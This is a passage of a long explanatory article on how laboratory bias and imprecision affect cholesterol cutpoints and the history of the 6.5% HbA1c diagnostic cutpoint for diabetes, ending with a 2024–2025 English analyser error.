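A bigger difference is that bias shifts everyone's results in the same direction, while random errors raise some results and lower others, so they hardly change the number of people labelled "high". The GAO's figures imply about 180 million American adults in 1994, so if every laboratory had read 3% high, about 9 million more of them would have had a "high" result on one perfectly repeatable test. Kroll, Ruddel and Elin modelled this problem in *A model for the effect of bias for cholesterol on the population at risk* in 1988, the year the NCEP guidelines appeared in full.

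*Effect of laboratory error* (1988), a paper in the *American Journal of the Medical Sciences*, describes a real case. In a group of roughly 114 people, adjusting for systematic laboratory error reduced the number with elevated cholesterol to 41, of whom 26 were at moderate risk and 15 at high risk. The paper concludes that small systematic errors can "greatly exaggerate" the number of people with a clinically important elevation, and recommends that laboratories regularly send their clients evidence of accuracy.

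Biases of this size were not rare, even among laboratories that had joined a programme to standardize their results. The GAO cites one such programme for laboratories of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, in which 63% of the laboratories had a bias of 3% or less and 87% had a bias of 5% or less. The other 13% would each have misclassified at least 18% of a population like the one in the College's table.

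The College proposed voluntary grades for assays, with "excellent" for a total error below 3%, "good" for 3 to 6%, and "acceptable" for 6 to 9%. Most of the assays in its survey were good and none were excellent. But two assays with the same total error get the same grade even if one misclassifies many more people. By the College's numbers, an assay with a total error of 6% misclassifies from 9% to 22% of people, depending on how much of the error is bias.

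### What counts as a misclassification

The College counted every change of category, even a true 199 reported as 201. Caudill, Cooper and colleagues (1998), in *Assessment of current National Cholesterol Education Program guidelines*, counted an error only when someone whose true level was desirable got a high-risk result, or the reverse. Their model combined bias, random error, day-to-day variation in a person's cholesterol, and the laboratory's quality control. For quality control, a laboratory runs samples of known cholesterol alongside the patients' samples and stops if the readings are off.

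They concluded that the NCEP's limits were adequate. If laboratories met the limits and ran at least four control samples with each batch, two at each of two concentrations, the probability of a correct classification stayed above 0.90 whatever the size of the bias. This is presumably because a large bias shows up in the control samples and stops the batch, while a small one changes each person's reading only slightly. The protection therefore depends on the controls having accurate target values. A laboratory that sets its targets from its own earlier readings would not detect a bias already present in those readings.

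For someone near a cutpoint, the chance of being misclassified depends heavily on the definition used. If a person's true cholesterol is 199, the assay has a bias of +3% and a CV of 3%, and day-to-day variation is the average 6.1%, the results centre on 205 with a standard deviation of about 14. The chance of a result of 200 or more, which the College counts as an error, is about 64%. The chance of a result of 240 or more, which Caudill and colleagues would count as an error for total cholesterol, is about 0.6%.

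Neither definition quite fits what doctors did with the results. Under the 1987 guidelines, an error that moved a result from 199 to 201 usually led to a retest and some advice about diet, so the College's count includes many errors with mild consequences. But an error that moved a result from 238 to 242 meant an LDL test for a patient with no other risk factors, and Caudill and colleagues would not have counted it. Their result is good evidence that laboratories meeting the limits rarely made gross errors, but it doesn't show that the limits ensured patients were correctly classified as above or below 240.

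### Desk-top analysers

The GAO also found studies that used analysers to classify real specimens. In one, the tightly controlled comparison of five desk-top analysers published in 1990, only two met the NCEP's limit for bias.

| Analyser | Bias at 200 mg/dL | CV | Specimens put in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak Ektachem DT-60 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Abbott Vision | 1.3% | 2.0% | 6% |
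| Reflotron | 6.3% | 13.3% | 17% |
| Seralyzer | 9.8% | 10.2% | 25% |
| DuPont Analyst | 9.7% | 2.6% | 26% |

The Seralyzer and the Analyst had almost the same bias and misclassified almost the same share of specimens, even though the Seralyzer's results were four times as scattered. The Reflotron had the most scattered results but a smaller bias, and it misclassified a smaller share than either. The investigators estimated the scatter from only 96 pairs of measurements, so small differences between devices mean little. The Analyst still shows how bias can go unnoticed. Its CV was within the NCEP's limit, so an operator who ran the same blood twice would have seen two similar numbers and had no reason to doubt them.

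A 1993 study of five devices counted results that put the patient in too high a category separately from those that put the patient in too low a category. With blood from a finger, the Vision read 8.4% high on average, and 18% of its results put the patient in too high a category. With whole blood from a vein, its bias was 4.0% and 6% of its results did so. It put no one in too low a category with either kind of sample. On the Reflotron, changing from finger to vein blood took the average bias from +4.1% to −0.8%. The share of results in too high a category fell from 14% to 3%, and the share in too low a category rose from 2% to 7%.

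The two worst devices erred in opposite directions. The QuickRead read 18% high on finger-stick blood and gave falsely high results 37.5% of the time. The Liposcan gave falsely low results for 37% of finger-stick samples and 47.5% of venous whole-blood samples. The GAO's summary, which gives misclassification rates of 17% to nearly 50% for some desk-top devices, covers both studies but leaves out the more accurate devices.

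Average bias can also make a device look more accurate than it is. The AccuMeter, then the only home cholesterol test on the American market, met the NCEP's 3% limit for average bias, but high readings cancelled low ones in that average. Individual results for finger blood differed from the reference laboratory's by 5.7%, ignoring the sign, and about a fifth of all results were off by more than 8.9%. By the 3.7 rule, a typical error of that size would put about one user in five in the wrong category. The Food and Drug Administration had allowed the device's sale because it was "substantially equivalent" to an analyser already on the market, a criterion that does not require a device to meet the NCEP's standards.

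### What a second test repairs

The GAO calculated how far a single result could stray from a true cholesterol of 240 mg/dL. Laboratory error at the NCEP's limits gives a range of 219 to 261. Adding the average day-to-day variation of 6.1% widens it to 201 to 279, which is nearly the whole borderline band and as much again above it. The percentage behind that range is

$$3+1.96\sqrt{3^2+6.1^2}\approx 16.3$$

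The first term, 3%, is the bias, and the square root combines the two kinds of scatter. Averaging two tests reduces the scatter but not the bias, so the total error falls to 12.4% and the range narrows to 210 to 270.

The GAO's range allows for bias in either direction, but any one laboratory has only one bias. At a laboratory that reads 3% high, the average of this patient's repeated tests approaches 247.

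The next table gives rough figures for the 3.7 rule applied to averages of several tests at one laboratory, with a CV of 3% for the assay and 6.1% for the patient.

| Tests averaged | Wrong category, no bias | Wrong category, 3% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 14% | 17% |
| 4 | 10% | 14% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 11% |

A 3% bias adds only two percentage points to the misclassification rate on a single test, such as one at a shopping mall, because the patient's own variation is much larger. Averaging repeat tests reduces that variation but not the bias, so the bias accounts for a larger share of the remaining error.

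Doctors also had ways to check whether two results agreed well enough to average. The GAO describes one called the relative range, which is the difference between the two results divided by their mean. If it is above 0.16, the doctor orders a third test. Results of 200 and 240 give 40/220 = 0.18, so the patient needs a third test. On an analyser that reads 10% high, the same two samples would give 220 and 264, and 44/242 is also 0.18. The check can detect scatter but not a proportional bias, because the bias cancels out of the ratio.

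Under the 1987 guidelines, someone with a true cholesterol of 245 whose first result was 195 could go five years before the next test. Averaging repeat tests therefore didn't help most people who got a falsely reassuring result from a device like the Liposcan.

### Risk groups in place of categories

American guidelines have since moved from sorting people by total cholesterol towards estimating their risk of heart attack and stroke, with cholesterol as one of several inputs. *Reducing Lipid Panel Error Allowances to Improve the Accuracy of Cardiovascular Risk* (2023), published in *Clinical Chemistry*, tested how measurement error affects classification under this approach. The study used the cholesterol and triglyceride results of 8,506 NHANES participants to sort them into the four risk groups of the 2018 US guidelines. Up to 10% of participants changed group when the study added bias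 and imprecision at the NCEP's limits, along with biological variation.

All of these simulated assays would have passed. The investigators call that degree of misclassification unacceptable and note that the NCEP's limits had stayed the same for almost three decades while assays improved. Tightening the limit for bias by one percentage point and holding the CV to 3% for every test reduced misclassification by up to 10%. This presumably means a tenth of the errors, since a drop of ten percentage points would have eliminated them all. If so, the gain is modest, and the study's other remedy, averaging several samples from each person, may help an individual patient more.

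The 10% is not comparable with the College's 13%. An error in the cholesterol assay changes a person's estimated risk less than it changes the cholesterol reading, because the estimate also depends on factors such as age and blood pressure.

The American College of Cardiology announced the current guideline, which replaces the 2018 one, on 13 March 2026 in *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia*. None of the ten main messages in the *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, by Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, contains a cutpoint for total cholesterol. For most adults without heart disease, the treatment decision starts from the estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event, which counts as low below 3%, borderline from 3%, intermediate from 5% and high from 10%. The guideline also has cutpoints for LDL cholesterol. For example,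 a statin is reasonable at 160 mg/dL or more, even for someone whose ten-year risk is low.

So the 200 and 240 mg/dL cutpoints are no longer used the way the NCEP used them in 1987. But total cholesterol is still part of the standard blood test, and errors in measuring it still affect treatment decisions in other ways.

A biased assay can misclassify people by distorting their risk estimate, although the equation used can matter more than the assay. According to NDTV's *American Heart Association's New Cholesterol Guidelines*, the older equations overestimated ten-year risk by 40 to 50%. They would have put a true risk of 4% at close to 6%, an error many times larger than any the NCEP allows a laboratory. The 2026 guideline replaces them with the PREVENT equations.

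Bias in total cholesterol also carries over into values calculated from it. Non-HDL cholesterol, for which the guideline sets treatment goals, is total cholesterol minus HDL. Suppose a patient on a statin has a non-HDL goal of below 130 mg/dL, a true total of 176 and a true HDL of 50. The true non-HDL is 126, which meets the goal. If the assay reads the total 3% high, the measured total is 181 and the non-HDL is 131, so the doctor may raise the dose. The guideline also recommends two newer LDL equations over the one that subtracts a fifth of the triglycerides, but these too start from total cholesterol. The NCEP eventually set an accuracy goal for LDL of at most 12% total error.

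Fixed cutpoints also persist on laboratory reports, where many laboratories print a table of thresholds beside the patient's results. The *ADLM Guidance Document on the Measurement and Reporting of Lipids and Lipoproteins* (2024), from an American body for laboratory medicine, describes this practice as confusing and recommends printing a single threshold for "desirable" values instead. It warns that such thresholds mostly lie between the 50th and 75th percentiles of healthy populations, so many patients will see an abnormal result. Many people also have true values close to a threshold in that range, and a small bias can move their measured values across it.

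## HbA1c at 6.5%: refused in 1997 and 2003, adopted in 2009 and 2010

The National Cholesterol Education Program issued its cutpoints while laboratories' cholesterol measurements still differed. Diabetes experts had the same problem with HbA1c and waited. In 1997 an expert committee working for the American Diabetes Association advised doctors not to diagnose diabetes from HbA1c, partly because laboratories had not standardized their assays. The committee gave the same advice in 2003, although most American assays had a common standard by then. An international committee accepted the test for diagnosis in 2009, with a cutpoint of 6.5%, and the Association did the same in 2010.

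Until then, the official way to diagnose diabetes was to measure blood glucose, either after an overnight fast or two hours after the patient drank a glucose solution. HbA1c was for monitoring people already diagnosed.

### Twenty methods and three units

HbA1c became central to diabetes care through the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which ended in 1993. Investigators randomly assigned 1,441 patients with insulin-dependent diabetes to intensive treatment (usually four insulin injections a day or a pump) or conventional treatment (one or two injections a day). Median HbA1c was 7.2% in the intensive group and 8.9% in the conventional group. Over an average of 6.5 years, intensive treatment reduced damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves by 35 to 76%. Every HbA1c measurement used the same closely standardized method.

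Ordinary laboratories used different methods. In *Glycohaemoglobin*, a consensus statement for Australian doctors, Colman, Goodall and colleagues (1997) counted four principal techniques and about 20 specific methods in use in Australia. Some methods measured HbA1c, while others measured HbA1, a larger fraction that includes HbA1c, or all haemoglobin with glucose attached. Laboratories reported all three as percentages, so a doctor could easily mistake one for another.

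The statement describes a study in which 29 laboratories in the state of Victoria received the same four blood samples. The last column below applies the later 6.5% cutpoint to their results.

| Target HbA1c | Lowest result | Highest result | Diagnosis with a 6.5% cutpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 4.1% | 6.8% | Depends on the laboratory |
| 6.7% | 5.1% | 9.3% | Depends on the laboratory |
| 8.5% | 6.7% | 11.9% | Diabetes everywhere |
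| 11.4% | 10.1% | 17.3% | Diabetes everywhere |

A range shows only the most extreme laboratories, and some of this spread came from the mixture of units. Results from Australia's quality assurance programme can be used to roughly separate the effect of units from other differences between laboratories. On a control sample with an HbA1c of 7.2%, laboratories that reported HbA1c gave results between 6% and 9%. With the other units included, the range was 6% to 12.6%. Agreeing on the unit would have removed the highest results but left a spread of three percentage points, nearly twice the difference between the two treatment groups in the DCCT.

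Imprecision made the problem worse. Laboratories normally accepted a batch of results if the control samples fell within three standard deviations of their mean. Colman and colleagues calculate that with a CV of 3%, this allows a 7% sample to read anywhere from 6.37% to 7.63% and a 9% sample from 8.19% to 9.81%. With a CV of 6%, the two ranges overlap. The statement recommends a CV below 3%, which only high-pressure liquid chromatography assays realistically achieved at the time.

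American laboratories were also measuring different fractions of glycated hemoglobin. *Interlaboratory comparison of glycohemoglobin results* (Naito, Goldstein and colleagues, 1991) describes how the College of American Pathologists revised its proficiency survey to compare laboratories only with others that measured the same fraction. Little, in *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization*, calls the lack of comparability in 1993 a major obstacle to implementing specific guidelines for diabetes care.

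Even countries that had standardized their own laboratories could disagree with each other. According to *Low carbohydrate diet in type 1 diabetes, long-term improvement and adherence*, a Swedish clinical audit, Sweden's national method, Mono-S, gave values about one percentage point below those on the DCCT scale. The audit also gives a formula for converting Mono-S results to the newer international unit, millimoles per mole, in which the 6.5% cutpoint is 48. Solving it for the Swedish value gives

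$$\frac{48 + 10.67}{10.45} \approx 5.6\%$$

A Swedish doctor who applied the 6.5% cutpoint to Mono-S results would have missed everyone whose result fell between 5.6% and 6.5%, even if all Swedish laboratories had agreed perfectly with one another.

### A standard borrowed from a trial

American chemists started work on standardization in April 1993. Their programme, the National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP), began in 1996. The NGSP's short history, *Background*, explains that the chemists adopted the DCCT's assay as an interim reference method because the trial's measurement system was still running for a follow-up study. A laboratory whose results were calibrated to that assay could tell a patient with an HbA1c of 8% what had happened to trial participants at 8%.

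The chemists had first hoped to send every laboratory the same calibrating material, but this worked for only some methods because of matrix effects. They used the design of the cholesterol reference network instead, and manufacturers adjusted each assay until its results on fresh samples matched the DCCT method.

### The refusal of 1997

Before 1997, the glucose cutpoints were only loosely connected to the harm diabetes causes. In 1979 the National Diabetes Data Group, which wrote the American criteria, set the fasting cutpoint at 140 mg/dL (7.8 mmol/L) because people above it tended to develop symptomatic diabetes. The group conceded that this was "an arbitrary decision".

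The 1997 committee, in its *Report of the Expert Committee on the Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (1997), examined retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Retinopathy is fairly specific to diabetes and can be seen in a photograph. The committee had data on 1,018 Egyptians, 960 Pima Indians and 2,821 participants in a US national survey. It divided each population into ten equal groups three separate times, by fasting glucose, by two-hour glucose and by HbA1c, and compared how common retinopathy was across the groups. Retinopathy was uncommon in the lower groups and rose steadily above a certain group. Within each population, the rise began in the same tenth for all three tests.

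HbA1c therefore picked out the people with damaged eyes about as well as glucose did. The committee used these results to lower the fasting glucose cutpoint to 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L), yet it recommended against HbA1c for diagnosis. The *International Expert Committee Report on the Role of the A1C Assay* (2009) attributes this partly to the lack of assay standardization. *A New Look at Screening and Diagnosing Diabetes Mellitus* (Saudek, Herman and colleagues, 2008) adds that the committee considered the test insensitive, meaning it missed too many people with diabetes.

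Sorting people into tenths by HbA1c does not require a standardized assay, which helps explain the refusal. If the Egyptian study's assay had read half a percentage point high for everyone, each person would still have been in the same tenth. The analysis could therefore show that HbA1c was associated with retinopathy without establishing a cutpoint that doctors elsewhere could use. Retinopathy began to rise somewhere between 6.0% and 7.0%, but a cutpoint chosen from that range would have been of little use when laboratories could report the same 6.7% sample as 5.1% or 9.3%.

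Doctors could also manage without HbA1c because they had glucose tests, while cholesterol had no such substitute. A cholesterol of 240 mg/dL also led first to further tests, whereas an HbA1c cutpoint would have determined whether someone was diagnosed with a lifelong disease.

### The refusal of 2003

According to Little, 98% of about 2,000 American laboratories were reporting their results as HbA1c or an equivalent by the end of 2002. That shows only that they were using a common unit, but the 2003 committee also accepted that the NGSP had standardized the vast majority of assays in the United States.

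In *Follow-up Report on the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (Genuth, Alberti and colleagues, 2003), the committee still refused to adopt HbA1c for diagnosis because of its "disadvantages". If poor standardization had been the only obstacle, the committee should have changed its mind, at least for the United States. Its members apparently thought standardization was necessary but not sufficient. The complaint about sensitivity would explain this, since better agreement between laboratories does not make a high cutpoint detect more people with diabetes.

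Many doctors reported using HbA1c for diagnosis before the committee accepted it. In a survey of 258 physicians at a 2005 conference, cited by Saudek and colleagues, 58% said they used it to diagnose diabetes and 49% said they used it for screening. These figures were self-reported and came from a convenience sample. A study of actual screening found that HbA1c accounted for only 2% of it, while 95% used a glucose test at a random time of day, the least sensitive option.

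David Sacks, a laboratory director at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, said in *A1c*, a 2010 article in the pathology magazine CAP Today, that about a third of the hospital's HbA1c results were below 6%. Few people with diabetes have values that low, so he assumed that doctors had ordered most of these tests for screening. According to the article, those doctors had not known which results to call diabetes because there was no recommended cutpoint. Doctors had used HbA1c for diagnosis despite the refusals, and each had to choose a cutpoint.

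### Three standard deviations above the mean

In 2008 a panel of six American specialists proposed a cutpoint of 6.5%. Saudek, who led the panel, had served on the committee that refused such a cutpoint in 2003. The panel reported that more than 99% of American laboratories now used methods certified by the NGSP. Metrika, a company that made HbA1c tests, sponsored the panel's meeting.

The panel derived its number from the distribution of HbA1c in a US national survey, where the mean was 5.17% and the standard deviation 0.45. Three standard deviations above the mean is 5.17 + 3 × 0.45 = 6.52%, just above 6.5%. An earlier analysis of the same distribution had proposed 6.1% for screening because it went up only two standard deviations. The survey gives no basis for choosing between two and three, and the panel acknowledged that precise cutpoints are "inevitably arbitrary".

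A higher cutpoint misses more people with diabetes but wrongly labels fewer people without it. Judged against fasting glucose, a cutpoint of 6.5% identified 43 to 44% of people with diabetes (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 99.6% of people without it (its specificity). Another analysis found that 5.8% gave the highest sum of the two, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 92%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people tested have undiagnosed diabetes by fasting glucose. The 6.5% cutpoint would find about 22 of them and wrongly label 4 others as having diabetes, while the 5.8% cutpoint would find 43 and wrongly label 76.

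The stricter number is easy to defend for a diagnosis that lasts a lifetime. But the method, like a laboratory's normal range, shows only that a result is unusual. Any error in the survey's assay also passes into the cutpoint. If the assay had read 0.2 points high, the mean and the cutpoint would both have been 0.2 points higher. Disagreement between laboratories would also have raised the cutpoint. If the survey had used many laboratories whose biases had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the overall standard deviation would have been √(0.45² + 0.3²) = 0.54, and the same rule would have produced a cutpoint of about 6.8%.

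Specialists still disagreed on the cutpoint. Before the international committee reported, MDedge's *HbA1c May Soon Be Top Diabetes Diagnostic Test* quoted one expert who saw useful properties in 6.5% but thought 5.5% was already cause for concern, and another who leaned towards 7.0% because of its significance for damage to small blood vessels.

### Retinopathy in nine countries

The International Expert Committee used a different approach to arrive at 6.5% in 2009. The American, European and international diabetes organizations appointed its 21 members, 8 of whom had also signed the 2003 refusal, including the chair, David Nathan. In Medical Economics' *Expert committee proposes HbA1c replace glucose levels*, Nathan said the proposal was the first major departure in 30 years from how doctors diagnosed diabetes.

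The committee's main new evidence came from DETECT-2, which pooled studies of about 28,000 people in nine countries, including the three populations from 1997. Graders assessed retinopathy from photographs of the eye. Across HbA1c intervals of half a percentage point, retinopathy began to rise above its background level at 6.5%. Moderate retinopathy, which is more specific to diabetes than the mildest changes, was "virtually nonexistent" among the roughly 20,000 people below 6.5%. Weighing sensitivity against specificity for detecting moderate retinopathy also supported a cutpoint of 6.5%.

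This is a better reason for a cutpoint than three standard deviations, because it connects the number with harm. It also depends more heavily on agreement between assays. Suppose retinopathy begins at a true HbA1c of 6.5% in two countries, but one country's assay reads half a point low. The first cases there will appear at 6.0%, and pooling data from both countries could lead to a cutpoint that is too low. Sweden's old national scale would have put the first cases even lower, at about 5.6%. If an assay reads half a point high instead, people with healthy eyes and true values just above 6.0% are recorded as above 6.5%, which makes the rise in retinopathy at 6.5% look weaker than it is.

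Analysts can correct for such differences if they know how the scales relate. *The IFCC reference measurement system for HbA1c*, a progress report on the international reference method, describes equations that link that method to the American, Japanese and Swedish scales. The link with the American scale did not drift over the six years. The link with the Japanese scale moved by 0.03 points a year, or nearly 0.2 points in total, so even a known conversion needs checking.

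Some of the pooled data must have predated most of the NGSP's work, since the 1997 committee had already used them. Those results could be on the DCCT scale only if the laboratory had reported on that scale from the start or the results were converted later. The absence of moderate retinopathy below 6.5% is mildly reassuring, because if a large study with many cases had used an assay that read far too low, some of those cases should have had results below 6.5%.

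The evidence for exactly 6.5% was weaker. Steps of half a point cannot distinguish a threshold of 6.5% from one of 6.3% or 6.7%, yet a laboratory bias of 0.2 points at the cutpoint changes many diagnoses. The analysis was also unpublished when the committee relied on it, and the report cites it as a personal communication from S. Colagiuri, a member of the committee.

Other studies have put the threshold elsewhere or failed to find one. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes*, a study of a Japanese town, mentions a French cohort in which an HbA1c of 6.0% best predicted later retinopathy, and an analysis of three populations in which retinopathy rose continuously with fasting glucose. The French result does not directly contradict DETECT-2, because the threshold for new retinopathy may differ from the threshold for retinopathy already present. Together, the studies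 support a cutpoint between 6.0% and 6.9% much better than they support choosing 6.5% over nearby values.

### Was glucose measured any better?

The 2009 committee compared HbA1c assays with the glucose assays doctors already relied on, whereas the two earlier committees had compared them with an ideal. It cited an analysis in which 41% of clinical instruments had a significant bias relative to the reference method for glucose, which could misclassify 12% of patients. It concluded that HbA1c assays were at least as accurate and precise as glucose assays.

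Another problem with glucose is that blood cells keep consuming it in the tube before the sample is analysed. In people without diabetes, one to four hours at room temperature can lower the reading by 3 to 10 mg/dL, even with a preservative. A delay can therefore bring the reading of someone with a true fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL below the 126 cutpoint. HbA1c is relatively stable after collection, and the patient does not have to fast.

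The committee also reported that fasting glucose varies by 12 to 15% from day to day within one person, while HbA1c varies by about 2%. HbA1c's advantage is smaller than this six- or sevenfold difference, because the variation has to be judged against the width of the band between normal and diabetes, which is proportionally narrower for HbA1c. The American Diabetes Association's band runs from 100 to 126 mg/dL for fasting glucose, a width of 23% of its midpoint, and from 5.7% to 6.5% for HbA1c, a width of 13%.

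Saudek and colleagues also summarize a study that repeated both tests in the same 685 people. It found a much smaller difference than the committee's figures suggest.

| | Fasting glucose | HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within a person, 2009 committee | 12 to 15% | about 2% |
| Width of the band, in multiples of that variation | 1.5 to 1.9 | 6.6 |
| Variation within a person, study of 685 people | 5.7% | 3.6% |
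| Width of the band, in multiples of that variation | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Share of the band covered by a 3% bias at the cutpoint | 15% | 24% |

HbA1c is by far the better test on the committee's figures, but neither test has a clear advantage on the figures from the 685 people. The last row matters more for laboratories. Because the HbA1c band is narrow, a bias of 3% covers a quarter of it, so an HbA1c assay with the same percentage accuracy as a glucose assay can misclassify more people. When the new cutpoint was introduced, Westgard, a website on laboratory quality control, similarly pointed out that a shift of 0.2 points at 6.5% is a bias of only 3%, which laboratory staff were used to ignoring.

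The certification rules of the time were looser than this. From September 2007 the NGSP required that 95% of the differences between a manufacturer's method and the reference lie within 0.85 percentage points. A method that read 0.5 points high on average would pass if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.17, because 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.17 is 0.83. It would also lower the effective cutpoint from 6.5% to 6.0%. As with total error for cholesterol, a single limit on the combined error allowed a precise assay to have a large bias.

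Methods in use later did much better than the rule required. In the College of American Pathologists' *Educational Discussion* (2018), the average results of different methods for a sample with a target of 6.12% ranged from 5.88% to 6.33%. The largest errors were a little over 0.2 percentage points in either direction, whereas the Australian laboratories of the 1990s had differed by three points.

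The comparison with glucose is still the committee's strongest argument. In the 1990s HbA1c results were so inconsistent that the first refusal was reasonable. By 2009 glucose assays also had a serious bias problem, but glucose was the established test, and nobody proposed to stop using it to diagnose diabetes.

### One number, different conditions

The committee's report gave its members' views and did not commit the organizations that had appointed them. As of November 2009, none of those organizations had endorsed the report, according to *International Expert Committee Report on the Role of the A1C Assay* (Gillett, 2009), a summary for clinical biochemists.

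The American Diabetes Association adopted the 6.5% cutpoint in 2010. *Hemoglobin A1c measurement for the diagnosis of Type 2 diabetes in children*, a commentary from the Pediatric Endocrine Society, attributes the change to standardized HbA1c measurement in most American laboratories and to population studies that had linked HbA1c to retinopathy. The Association kept glucose testing as an alternative and said, as Little quotes it, that the HbA1c test should use "a method that is certified by the NGSP".

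As with cholesterol, a certified method does not guarantee a well-run laboratory. Little says every laboratory should also take part in a proficiency survey that uses fresh blood. American regulators moved more slowly than the Association. In May 2013, the Food and Drug Administration first allowed a company to market an HbA1c test for diagnosing diabetes, according to Healio's *Scientific organizations collaborate to improve assay reliability* (2013).

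The World Health Organization had to consider countries with no equivalent of the NGSP. WHO's *Use of Glycated Haemoglobin (HbA1c) in the Diagnosis of Diabetes Mellitus* (2011) recommends the same 6.5% cutpoint, provided that laboratories have stringent quality assurance, assays follow the international reference values, and the patient has no condition that distorts the result. WHO graded the evidence as moderate and the recommendation as conditional. It judged the assay too poorly standardized in many countries to recommend universally, and left the decision to each country. It also advised governments to make accurate glucose testing available in primary care before introducing HbA1c for diagnosis.

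WHO's decision is better evidence that experts treated standardization as a requirement than the refusals are. The same retinopathy data applied everywhere by 2011, but WHO accepted the cutpoint only where laboratories' results agreed.

The organizations agreed less about results just below the cutpoint. The international committee considered people with an HbA1c from 6.0% up to 6.5% to be at particularly high risk, the American Diabetes Association started its risk range at 5.7%, and WHO found too little evidence to interpret any value below 6.5%.

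### Objections that better assays can answer

In his 2009 critique *HbA1c for diabetes diagnosis*, Kilpatrick questioned the committee's proposal that doctors should usually diagnose type 2 diabetes from HbA1c alone. He accepted that the old objection about standardization had weakened. His remaining worries included haemoglobin variants, inherited forms of the protein that one analyser may detect and another may miss.

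The assay causes part of that problem. A person who carries one copy of the sickle-cell gene has both haemoglobin S and ordinary haemoglobin, and some methods give wrong results for the mixture. Saudek and colleagues report that in 2008, 14% of American laboratories used a method with clinically significant interference from haemoglobin S. They expected a change to one widely used method to reduce this to 5% within months. For haemoglobin C, another common variant, they expected a fall from about 11% to about 5%. Manufacturers can fix this kind of error, and a laboratory that serves many carriers can choose a method without it.

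Differences between laboratories have also shrunk but not disappeared. *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*, a review of hormone and diabetes tests, describes a trial in which 2,166 laboratories in 17 European countries measured the same two levels of HbA1c. Overall bias was low, but results still varied between laboratories, and some countries and methods did better than others.

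### Objections that they cannot

In *Navigating hemoglobin A1C measurements for diabetes care*, a 2025 article for laboratory staff, Sofronescu warns that both HbA1c tests and patients vary. Two people with the same average glucose can have different HbA1c levels, and even a perfect assay will show that difference.

The main reason is the age of their red blood cells. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin irreversibly, so older cells have accumulated more of it. Haemolytic anaemia destroys red cells early and lowers HbA1c roughly in proportion to the drop in their average age. If a patient's cells are on average 10% younger than usual, an HbA1c that would have been 7.0% becomes 6.3%, which is below the 6.5% cutpoint, and the patient is not diagnosed. Removing the spleen has the opposite effect, because old cells stay in circulation longer. WHO lists certain anaemias, malaria and haemoglobin variants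 among the most important factors affecting HbA1c worldwide, and some of the countries where variants are common also have the least access to the test.

For a single patient, this works like a bias that no reference method can correct, because the assay has measured HbA1c correctly. The doctor has to recognize the condition and use a glucose test instead.

HbA1c may also differ between groups of people with the same average glucose. Two clinical studies that Saudek and colleagues cite found it 0.4 to 0.7 points higher in Black Americans than in white Americans, possibly for reasons unrelated to glucose. If glucose explains none of the difference, a Black patient with an HbA1c of 6.5% has the same average glucose as a white patient with 5.8 to 6.1%. The panel thought the question needed more research.

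The most common complaint is that HbA1c and glucose often give different diagnoses. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* compared them in 10,416 American adults with no history of diabetes, using both fasting and two-hour glucose. An HbA1c of 6.5% or more identified only 25.9% of those who had diabetes by either glucose test, with a specificity of 99.7%. The study's figures imply that about 60 in every 1,000 people had diabetes by glucose. HbA1c detected about 16 of them and also classified as diabetic about 3 people whose glucose was below both cutpoints. Sensitivity was only 14% among people in their twenties and 7% among the thinnest participants.

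These numbers would count heavily against HbA1c only if glucose were a definitive measure of diabetes, and fasting and two-hour glucose also disagree with each other, as the 1997 committee acknowledged. Adding the two-hour test probably explains much of the drop in sensitivity from the 43 to 44% that Saudek and colleagues had reported against fasting glucose alone. WHO found the three tests about equally good when judged by retinopathy. The committee's supporters can also argue that a convenient test reaches more people. If everyone who visits a clinic takes a test that detects 44% of cases, it will find more cases than a perfect test taken by only a third of them.

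That reply is reasonable for a population but is little help to a person with an HbA1c of 6.2% and glucose well into the diabetic range. WHO therefore states that an HbA1c value below 6.5% does not exclude diabetes diagnosed by glucose.

The best HbA1c cutpoint can depend on which glucose test defines diabetes, even within one population. According to the *RSSDI clinical practice recommendations for the management of type 2 diabetes mellitus*, issued by an Indian diabetes society in 2017, a study in Chennai found the best cutpoint to be 6.1% when two-hour glucose defined diabetes and 6.4% when fasting glucose did. Disagreement between HbA1c assays does not explain this gap of 0.3 points. A study in Andhra Pradesh supported a cutpoint just above 6.3%. The society's panel still chose 6.5%, but decided that HbA1c should not be the sole measure.

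### Which test should confirm the first?

All these groups wanted a second abnormal result before diagnosing someone without symptoms, but they differed on which test should provide it. Saudek and colleagues proposed requiring a glucose test to confirm an HbA1c of 6.5 to 6.9%, and accepting a second HbA1c only if the first was 7.0% or more. The 2009 committee preferred to repeat the HbA1c and advised against mixing methods, because the tests do not always agree and the result could be confusing.

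In the study of 10,416 adults, about 15% of the people with an HbA1c of 6.5% or more had neither glucose result in the diabetic range. A glucose test would not have confirmed the HbA1c result in those people, though some of them may well have had high average glucose. But confirming with glucose protects patients from a biased HbA1c assay, which a second HbA1c from the same analyser cannot do, as the repeat-test calculation showed.

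WHO allowed either HbA1c or glucose as the second test. If a doctor has measured both and only one is abnormal, WHO advises repeating the abnormal test by the same method. When a laboratory's HbA1c results are 0.3 points too high, a patient with a true HbA1c of 6.3% and normal glucose would probably get a 6.6% or so again on the repeat test. The doctor would then diagnose diabetes despite the normal glucose result. The rule depends on the laboratory having no significant bias, which was not the case in parts of England in 2024 and 2025.

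## England, 2024 and 2025: a biased HbA1c analyser and wrong diabetes diagnoses

The Premier Hb9210 is a laboratory analyser for HbA1c made by Trinity Biotech of Dublin. In 2024 some English hospital laboratories that used it began reporting results that were too high, and doctors told some people without diabetes that they had it. In September 2025 the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests* reported that at least 55,000 people would need another blood test.

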